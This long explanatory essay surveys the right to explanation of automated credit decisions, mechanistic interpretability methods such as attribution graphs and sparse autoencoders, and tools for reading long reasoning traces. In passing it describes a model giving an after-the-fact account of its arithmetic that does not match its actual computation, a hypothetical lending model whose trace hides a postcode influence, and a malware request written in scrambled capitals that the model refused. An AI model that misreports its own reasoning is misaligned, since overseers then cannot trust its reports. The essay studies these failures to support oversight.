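A short explanation can be accurate and still hide how a model treats other people. Suppose a second lender follows the same rule as the first, except that in one postcode it approves only applicants with a guarantor. It refuses someone there who has a low income, a past default and no guarantor. Either lender could truthfully tell this applicant, "We would have approved you with a guarantor." A fuller explanation under the Court's standard should mention the postcode, but the applicant can't easily tell if the second lender leaves it out.

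*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer group BEUC, similarly warns that organisations using opaque algorithms may escape adequate scrutiny, and argues that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. CK's case shows why a readable explanation isn't enough. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information she had received was false, and she couldn't check it without more data.

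One answer is to give auditors and regulators more than the applicant gets. An auditor with all 16 of the second lender's decisions would find two people with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor. They differ only in postcode, and the lender approves just one of them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach to confidential information. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person should see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An official checking CK's explanation could therefore see the other people's scores that the expert wanted, without CK seeing them.

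The AI Act also gives authorities more access to information than it gives applicants. Bodies that protect fundamental rights and need documentation about AI systems for their work can obtain it through the national authorities that supervise the market. However, the Future of Privacy Forum reported in 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain systems.

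In the US, bank regulators have loosened their guidance on checking models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new document doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. According to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the third agency said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticize banks for not following it.

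Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has also criticised the OCC's guidance on AI, arguing that it ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons (reported by NJTODAY.NEWS in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

Giving authorities a fuller record protects applicants only if someone examines it and can act on it. CK won a final ruling in 2019 and was still trying to get it enforced when the Court gave its judgment in February 2025.

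## Scope and detail in diagrams of a language model's internals, 2020 to 2026

Training shapes a language model's internal steps and nobody writes them down, so the model's developer cannot look them up the way a lender can look up a written rule for combining an applicant's data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find those steps and describe them in terms people can follow. They have to choose how large the parts in their description should be, and whether to describe what the parts do for one prompt (a text given to the model) or for all prompts.

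### Components, neurons and features

A language model's input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons processes the information at each token. An explanation could use either whole blocks or single neurons as its units.

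Blocks are too coarse for most purposes, because one block does many unrelated jobs. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that when coarse methods identify components as important, many of the neurons inside them are irrelevant. A series of articles that began in 2020 traced "circuits" of neurons in image models, which are groups of connected units that do a job together. In language models, though, one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

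A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It splits the activity at one point in the model into features, which are patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept. If x is the activity (a long list of numbers) and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it from features with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, training typically minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

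The first term rewards accuracy. The second keeps most features at zero for any given token, so a person has to look at only a few. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The full set of features is called the dictionary. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists its interpretability research in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, including a 2023 paper on extracting features from a one-layer model and a 2024 paper on extracting them from Claude 3 Sonnet. To label a feature, a person or another model reads the texts that activate it most and notes what they have in common.

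### Why a bigger dictionary gives finer features

The researcher sets the granularity by choosing the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for US states, while a larger one can have 50, one for each state. This is called feature splitting, and it lets the larger dictionary reconstruct the model's activity more accurately without activating more features at a time.

A related problem, feature absorption, makes the remaining general features fail to activate in some cases where they should. Suppose a dictionary has both a "US state" feature and a "Texas" feature. A text about Texas should activate both, but the sparsity penalty is lower if only the "Texas" feature activates and also carries the information that Texas is a state. The "US state" feature then means "US states except Texas", so its label is wrong in a way that's easy to miss.

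In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for a general feature of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary might yield more general features, but it would capture less of what the model does.

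Matryoshka autoencoders, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, avoid choosing a single size. They train several nested dictionaries together, and each must reconstruct the activity without the features that only the larger ones have:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + the sparsity penalty,

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ the next smallest, and so on. If the smallest has room for "US state" but not for "Texas", it needs the general feature for texts about Texas too, so the feature can't develop a hole there. Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested the design in 2025 on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found less absorption and better separation of concepts than with ordinary sparse autoencoders, and slightly less accurate reconstruction. The researcher still fixes the number of levels and their sizes before training, and nothing guarantees that one of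 them is the level a particular question needs.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features are active inside a model and adds links to show how one leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues build such a graph in four steps.

1. **Replace parts of the model.** They train a "cross-layer transcoder", a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the blocks of neurons do, instead of only describing their activity. Its features take the place of the neurons.
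2. **Trace influence for one prompt.** They run the prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. A contribution is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight of the link, so a feature with strength 2 and a link of 0.5 contributes 1. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
3. **Prune.** They delete the features and links with little influence on the output.
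4. **Group.** They sort the remaining features by hand into larger units called supernodes, and draw a diagram of those.

The replacement built with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model produced the same next token as the original on only 50% of a selection of prompts that were neither trivial nor beyond the model. For each graph, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which correct whatever the features got wrong, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The outputs then match exactly for that prompt. This fidelity is guaranteed by construction, but it is not evidence of faithfulness, because the replacement may reach the output by different steps.

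Pruning has to count indirect influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 40% from a "Texas" feature, and that "say Austin" gets 70% of its own input from "Texas". The direct link gives "Texas" an influence of 40%, but the route through "say Austin" adds 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, for a total of 82%. If A is the table of all direct shares, the table of total influence is

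B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers routes with two links, A³ covers routes with three, and so on. The calculation drops the signs of the links, so a feature that suppresses the output counts as much as one that promotes it.

By default, the method keeps the features responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of links by about 500. Ameisen and colleagues varied the setting for a prompt about an invented acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph, with more weight on influential nodes:

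| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Dropping the 99 least influential nodes loses 0.04, while going from 55 nodes to 27 loses 0.12. A reader who can manage only a few dozen nodes therefore loses a good deal.

The choice of transcoder also affects how much detail a graph shows, even before pruning. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with a separate dictionary for each layer produced a chain of seven links consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merged these into features of the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the layer-by-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The merged graph hides this, so it is unfaithful if the model itself works that way.

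### Dallas in a thousand features and in five groups

The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

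The grouped diagram shows the two-step route, in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" combines with "say a capital" to produce "say Austin". It also shows a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both methods at once. The grouping hides many differences between features. For example, one feature in the "Texas" group responds to texts about law and government in Texas, but its connection to law hardly matters for this prompt.

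How much such a diagram leaves out is easier to see in Gemma 2 2B, because Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured it for nearly the same prompt. They compared groups that people had made by hand with groups from their own automatic method. "End-to-end influence" is the share of the influence passing from the prompt to the output that flows through the grouped features:

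| Version of the graph | Features included | Boxes to read | Completeness | End-to-end influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrouped | 1,182 | none | not given | not given |
| Grouped automatically | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 53% |
| Grouped by hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 30% |

The five-box diagram is easy to follow, but it leaves out 70% of the influence from the prompt to the answer. The automatic version accounts for much more of that influence with only three extra boxes. However, each box represents 57 features on average instead of four, which makes its label harder to check.

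Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They report that a trained person can identify the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, but that understanding the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, not counting tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an estimate of a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

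Some failures are due to the copied attention patterns. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" was the source, but not why the model attended to it. In another case, someone wrote a request for malicious software in scrambled capitals, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

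### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph is a local explanation. Its error nodes and attention patterns come from a single prompt, and it shows only the features active on that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues had to build another graph to find out how Haiku handles a question about Oakland. The new graph had the same shape, with California in place of Texas, but two similar graphs don't establish a general rule. Feature splitting also makes graphs harder to compare, because the model may use different features for the same concept in different prompts.

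Part of each link between features stays the same for every prompt, and in principle a researcher could draw a global circuit from those fixed weights, but interference makes this difficult. Because millions of features share the same channels, two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which never has any effect. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest links of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear connection to games.

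They tried rescaling each weight by how often the two features are active together:

new weight = fixed weight × (average of aᵢ × aⱼ) / (average of aⱼ),

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the strengths of the earlier and the later feature. If the two never occur together, the new weight is zero. This removed many of the meaningless links, but it also made some tiny weights look important. It can also miss suppression completely, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time as it.

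Limiting the range of inputs worked better. For sums of two numbers below 100, there are only 10,000 possible prompts, so the researchers could see exactly when each feature is active. Most of the links then made sense. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", for example, both feed into one for "the answer ends in 5". For 36 + 59, one set of features works out the last digit while another estimates the size of the answer, and the two combine to give 95. (When asked how it got there, the model describes carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.)

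This is a regional explanation, and addition is an unusually convenient region. Even there, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features when they relied on sample texts, for example labelling a "6 + 9" feature "the answer ends in 5". They expected worse confusion in areas such as refusals, where nobody can list every case. In July 2025 Anthropic published follow-up work on interference and a way to add explanations of attention to attribution graphs, but each graph still explains only a single prompt.

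### When a coarse description is correct

A diagram with five boxes can't match a language model in every detail, so its correctness has to be judged another way. In causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, a coarse description is correct if changing one of its parts has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the model.

Suppose a network makes the same 16 decisions as the invented lender. Someone describes the network this way: it first checks whether the applicant's finances are sound (a high income and no past default), then approves anyone with sound finances or a guarantor. To test this description, a researcher records the activity that supposedly represents "sound finances" while the network processes an applicant who has them. The researcher then inserts that activity while the network processes an applicant with a low income, a past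 default and no guarantor. If the description is correct, the network should now approve the second applicant.

But the network might instead check for "a high income or a guarantor", then for "no past default or a guarantor", and approve if both checks succeed. This gives the same 16 decisions, so comparing ordinary outputs could not have revealed the mistake. If the researcher inserts a "yes" from the first check, however, the second check still fails and the network still refuses.

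Fine and coarse descriptions of the same network can both pass the test, as long as every change to a part has the predicted effect, so a reader can choose a level of detail without giving up correctness. A strict pass requires every possible swap to work, but with real language models researchers try only a sample.

In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the diagram to fit the result.

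Birardi and Paulo repeated the swap on a much larger scale with Gemma 2 2B. Besides capitals, they tested questions about the authors of books, the founders of companies and the first names of painters. As controls, they swapped random features from the same layers, and features chosen only for their influence:

| Questions | Swaps tested | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
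|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly correspond to something real, though much less reliably for paintings. The figures also come from a lenient test, because a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. They did a similar search for the controls.

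Interventions have other weaknesses as evidence. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well beyond their normal range to change an output. When they kept attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next was almost certain to match the graph, so only the later effects tested the graph. They also applied the same disturbances to the replacement model and the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. These results support the broad outline of the diagrams more than their details.

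### Whose groups are they?

Grouping features is the step where an analyst's expectations can most easily affect the result. Ameisen and colleagues call it "inherently somewhat subjective". In their acronym example, they combined three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered there. For a prompt about electronics, the same features might belong in different groups. They also leave out features they consider boring, such as those that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics, and they deliberately don't measure how much of the output the final diagram explains. An analyst who expects a two-step route through Texas could build one from the features that fit and leave out the rest.

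Automatic grouping makes the choices repeatable. It became practical for outside researchers after Anthropic released tools for open models, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules to sort each feature by where it responds on four or five extra prompts. One feature seemed to respond to the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, but on the extra prompts it was active on whatever word came just before "capital", so it belongs with the features that promote "capital". Anyone can trace a decision back to a threshold and change it, although Birardi and Paulo chose the thresholds and the four possible roles themselves.

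*ADAG* (2026) uses neurons instead of trained features. It groups neurons with similar causes and effects, and a language model then summarises each group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) also use a language model to form the groups. GPT-5 mini reads a short description of each feature, names groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, and then merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

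Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had grouped. They gave a language model a description of a group and asked it to find the one member among ten features, then to find the five texts out of ten that activate the group:

| Groups | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| By GPT-5 mini, 50 features considered | 80.8% | 81.7% |
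| By GPT-5 mini, all features considered | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The large lead in the middle column probably overstates the difference in quality, because GPT-5 mini sorted the features by their descriptions and the test also used descriptions. People sorting by hand can also consider a feature's position and connections. On the texts, the groups made by hand did about as well as GPT-5 mini's.

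The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's strength made that answer more likely. On sums, however, the labels were too coarse to show the separate routes that Ameisen and colleagues had found.

Expectations can also guide how a language model reads a diagram. GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens along with the descriptions, and its training presumably covered the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so it can look for the same box a person would. Such knowledge helps least with addition, because the real method is unlike the one in textbooks.

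Random groups do badly in both studies, so the boxes are not purely the analyst's invention. But more than one grouping can pass the same test. In Birardi and Paulo's experiment with Dallas as the target, swapping the automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states, and swapping the hand-made groups did so for 38. The two versions performed almost equally well, though they differ greatly in size. An analyst's expectations may therefore determine which of several workable descriptions the reader sees.

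### Descriptions in plain language

Another approach does away with the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in ordinary English and another to reconstruct the state from that description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the greater the reward for the description. They measure success as

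1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average state).

Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation doesn't survive the trip through English.

A written description of a model's internal state can be as general or specific as its writer likes, whereas a sparse autoencoder is limited to the features in its dictionary. In a poem whose first line ends in "grab it", a description of Claude Opus 4.6's internal state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into internal states. When they added the difference to the model's activity, it stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time.

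Specific details are the least reliable part of the descriptions. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and ignore much of the detail. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that the rate of false claims doesn't fall with training.

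The descriptions can still be useful as leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

A description of this kind covers only one token at one layer, so it covers even less than an attribution graph and doesn't show how one state leads to the next. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar criticism in its title. A text can contain enough clues to identify an internal state without indicating which of them affected the output.

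In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing extended the method to several layers and tokens at once and reduced the number of false claims (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*). They also tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that it had silently made something up. Scores on all their tests rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them.

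## Making long reasoning traces readable, 2024 to 2026

An attribution graph can take hours to understand, even for a short prompt. A reasoning trace looks much easier because the model writes it in ordinary language, but it can be longer than most people would read to check one answer. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions.

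Readers may see the raw trace, a summary of it, or an explanation written after the answer. None of these necessarily matches the computation that produced the answer. The raw trace plays some part in that computation, because the model generates each token from the ones before it, but much of the computation happens inside the model's layers and never appears as text. For example, a language model assessing loan applications could refuse an applicant partly because of their postcode, yet write a trace that discusses income and guarantors at length, never mentions the postcode, and still reads like a complete argument.

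A summary can't fix that omission, because the model that writes it is usually given only the text of the trace. The summary may also leave out things that were in the trace. An explanation written afterwards can describe the computation even less accurately. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave this kind of explanation when it claimed to have carried the one in a sum.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that traces and their summaries resemble careful human thought, so people may defer to a system more than its abilities justify. They would discourage asking models to give users reasons at all. The argument is conceptual, with no new experiment. Its conclusion seems too strong, because a trace that omits one influence can still help a reader find an arithmetic mistake.

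### What the main providers show

The leading US developers mostly do not release raw traces. According to Anthropic's programming guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace. Programmers can choose to receive a summary written by a different model, no text at all or, in a trial version, only the short progress updates that some models write between tool uses. The default on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, is no text. Several Claude models can also refuse requests to include their reasoning in the answer.

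OpenAI doesn't return the reasoning text of its hosted models. Programmers have to request a summary instead, according to an edition of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* from when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model. Some models offered a concise summary and others a detailed one. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini's summaries are also off by default, and programmers can turn them on but can't set their length.

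All three companies also have settings for how much reasoning the model does, but these don't control how that reasoning is explained. OpenAI's "effort" setting can range from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Google says its thinking levels apply to the model's raw thoughts and not to the summaries. Users have less control over the detail of explanations than doctors had in 1980, when they could type "WHY 4" into TEIRESIAS and get a step of roughly the size they wanted.

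A summary's length may not suit the question either. In one of OpenAI's examples, a six-word answer to a question about the capital of France comes with a reasoning summary of more than 70 words. The summary mentions the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer doesn't include one.

Raw traces are easier to get from models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers the company's open models, whose traces are available to anyone who runs them. Conklin and North (2026) report in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* that APIs for the Chinese models Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 also return the reasoning text. Researchers who study how people read traces have often used another Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, because its traces are also available.

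Anthropic says it summarises reasoning traces to prevent misuse. It probably also wants to keep competitors from using the raw traces to train their own models.

### Four versions of the same reasoning

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the traces that are best for training models are also the easiest for people to read. They used questions about which facts in a passage were true at the same time, and prepared four kinds of text to go with the answers:

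- the raw trace from DeepSeek R1
- a summary of that trace in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o mini
- an explanation written after the answer, also by GPT-4o mini
- a correct derivation that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts.

The third kind is GPT-4o mini's account of R1's decision. In the prompt, GPT-4o mini was told that it had answered the question correctly and asked for the reasoning behind "your answer", but the answer was R1's.

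Each kind of text had its own group of 25 online raters. They saw five questions with answers, and rated the text that came with each one from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

| Statement or question | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Algorithm's derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
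| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of 125 whole-number ratings would be a whole number, so they are probably averages. Raw traces did worst on every measure. Bhambri and colleagues tested statistical significance only for the difference between raw traces and the algorithm's derivations, which was significant throughout.

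When Bhambri and colleagues used the texts to train four small language models, the order was nearly reversed. Training on raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the algorithm's derivations were among the least effective. The researchers conclude that developers should use traces to improve performance and produce separate explanations for users.

That advice rests on ratings, though, and the study didn't ask anyone to predict an answer or find a mistake. The ratings for missing steps show the problem, because people thought the summaries had fewer gaps than the full traces, even though a summary of under 100 words leaves out most of a long trace. Each rater saw only one kind of text and couldn't tell what was missing from it. A raw trace full of false starts may feel less complete than a tidy summary that omits them.

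### Dividing a trace into phases

ReTrace, the system that Felder and colleagues built, keeps the original text and adds an outline. It works in three stages:

1. A program splits the trace at its line breaks and numbers the pieces.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, groups consecutive pieces into phases and subphases, labels them and summarises each one.
3. The program puts the original text back under these headings and displays the result.

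The labels come from an earlier study of DeepSeek R1, whose traces usually go through the same phases. R1 restates the problem, works out a first solution, often checks and refines it, and then settles on an answer. Subphases have more specific labels, such as "Pausing to Rethink" or "Try Alternative".

In one example, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much. By the end of the second phase, R1 has worked out that she needs another $5. It then repeats the arithmetic, rereads the question and sets up an equation, getting $5 each time. A reader of the outline can see that the rest is checking and stop there. The outline also includes evaluative wording from Gemini, such as "rigorously verified" in its summary of R1's checking, and a reader would have to open the phase to decide whether that is fair.

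ReTrace has two displays that both use progressive disclosure. One shows a block for each phase, and clicking a block opens its subphases and then the original text. The blocks make the structure clear, but they start out the same size even if one phase is ten times as long as another. The other display is a timeline on which longer phases take up more room. This makes the order and proportions clear, though a short, important phase can be easy to miss.

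Felder and colleagues tested both displays against plain text with 18 people. Each person answered questions about three traces, one in each format. The first, second, fourth and fifth rows show medians:

| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline | Significantly better than plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the person's summary of R1's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | not reported |
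| Error in estimating the share of checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | blocks |
| People who found the step where R1 became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 | not reported |
| Ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 | timeline |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15 | blocks |
| People who judged R1's answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 | not reported |

The most striking result is the least informative, because ReTrace displayed the share of checking on the screen, while people with plain text had to estimate it from pages of unlabelled reasoning. The true shares for the three traces were 65.3%, 88.3% and 45.5%. A ReTrace user who saw 65.3% and typed 65 would have been off by 0.3 points.

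People using ReTrace wrote better summaries of R1's strategy, but they could see Gemini's summaries while writing, so they may have understood the trace better or just paraphrased Gemini's. Finding the step where R1 became confident required more reading, and people did worse at it with the timeline than with plain text.

The study can't show whether an outline helps people catch a wrong answer, because the problems were easy to check and nearly everyone judged the answers correctly in every format. Readable reasoning could also mislead people, since Conklin and North cite research in which highlighted reasoning made wrong answers more persuasive.

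Several participants noticed how much of the trace was repetition, which they had missed in plain text. When R1 was asked how many years passed between a truce that ended in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422, checking took up 88% of the steps in its trace. The time people spent on the three formats did not differ significantly, possibly because they spent time exploring the displays.

### A trace that readers can edit

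*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which goes further by letting readers change the reasoning before they see an answer. Hippo turns R1's trace into a tree of topics. For a question about where to travel in spring, a branch on beaches might split into popular resorts and quieter places.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, builds the tree and marks R1's assumptions about the user. If the trace raises a question about the user's budget, Hippo stops and asks the user. Users can also edit, add, delete or regenerate any part of the tree. When they have finished, Hippo puts the edited text back into R1's reasoning, and R1 writes a new answer from it.

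Pang and colleagues compared Hippo with an ordinary trace that people could also edit. Sixteen participants used each version on a personal dilemma, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who don't want help. They then rated both versions on a scale from 1 to 7. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good:

| What people rated | Ordinary trace | Hippo | p-value |
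|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of its topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Wish to use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
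| Caution in reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which the first five are. But asking nine questions makes it more likely that a result will fall below 0.05 by chance. If these p-values are uncorrected, only the first two would pass the Holm correction, the stricter test that Felder and colleagues used. The ratings also show only that people felt they understood the reasoning better, not that they did. A dilemma about elderly parents has no correct answer to test people against.

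How people used Hippo may be more informative. Everyone answered its questions, but they rarely edited anything without being asked. One participant said of the ordinary trace, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Hippo made a long trace manageable by choosing the places where the user's knowledge mattered. But one person took the repeated questions as a sign that the model wasn't very good.

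Hippo also had a button that folded part of the tree into a summary. Nobody used it while the tree was growing, and only three people used it afterwards. Participants preferred to see everything as it appeared. One suggested starting with a short version that people could expand, which is how ReTrace works.

Editing the reasoning influences the next answer, because R1 generates that answer from the edited text. But this doesn't show that the original text caused the original answer. Another feature, which highlights the parts of the tree related to a sentence in the answer, doesn't show causation either. GPT-4o finds these links by judging which pieces of reasoning support the sentence, so a link shows that the two texts fit together, but R1 could have reached the conclusion in some other way.

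### Whether a weaker model can carry on

Testing legibility on human readers is slow, so some researchers use models instead. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) assume that a legible trace shows enough working for someone less capable to continue it. They give a weak model the first part of a trace, have it finish the problem, and then check its answer, repeating this with longer and longer parts.

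A trace's "transfer utility" is the weak model's average accuracy over all these lengths. Suppose the weak model solves 20% of a set of problems after reading a quarter of each trace, 50% after half, 80% after three-quarters and 100% after the whole trace, for an average of 62.5%. If another set of traces gives 10%, 10%, 20% and 100%, the average is 35%. Both sets lead to the right answers when read in full, but the first scores higher because its earlier steps are more useful to the weak model.

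A trace could get a high score by giving away the answer in its first line. A second measure therefore looks at where in the trace the weak model first succeeds:

evenness = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log n,

where h(x) is the share of traces for which the first success comes at point x, and n is the number of points tested. If successes are spread equally over all the points, the result is 1. If they all come at the same point, it is 0.

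Roytburg and colleagues applied this to 84,396 traces from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from law school admission tests. The weak models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Here are the results for half of the models, with 1 as the best rank:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for short traces | Rank for transfer utility |
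|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 1 | 7 |

According to the paper's abstract, traces from the best-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the four most accurate models, scored very high on it. Across all the models, more accurate ones tended to score somewhat lower, with a correlation of −0.39. Longer traces tended to score higher, with a stronger correlation of 0.68. The ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so length wasn't the whole explanation. It also stayed fairly similar when they excluded the parts of traces that already contained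 the answer.

The ranking had some practical value for checking answers. When weak models judged whether a mathematics trace was correct, their warnings were more reliable if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. The pattern held partly for logic. It disappeared for science after the adjustment for length, probably because weak models lack the facts to check a scientific claim, even when the trace sets out the steps clearly.

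DeepSeek R1 came third in this ranking, yet Bhambri's raters found its traces hard to follow. The results are compatible because Roytburg and colleagues compared R1 with other reasoning models, while the raters' alternatives were short texts. Still, a weak model doesn't get bored or lose its place after 4,000 tokens, and repetition that tires a person may even help it. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that legibility for people could differ and leave that to future work.

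### Finding the steps that mattered

Readers could skip much of a long trace if they knew which steps affected the answer. Transfer utility shows when the text contains enough for a different model to succeed, but it doesn't identify those steps, because the model that wrote the trace may have relied on something else.

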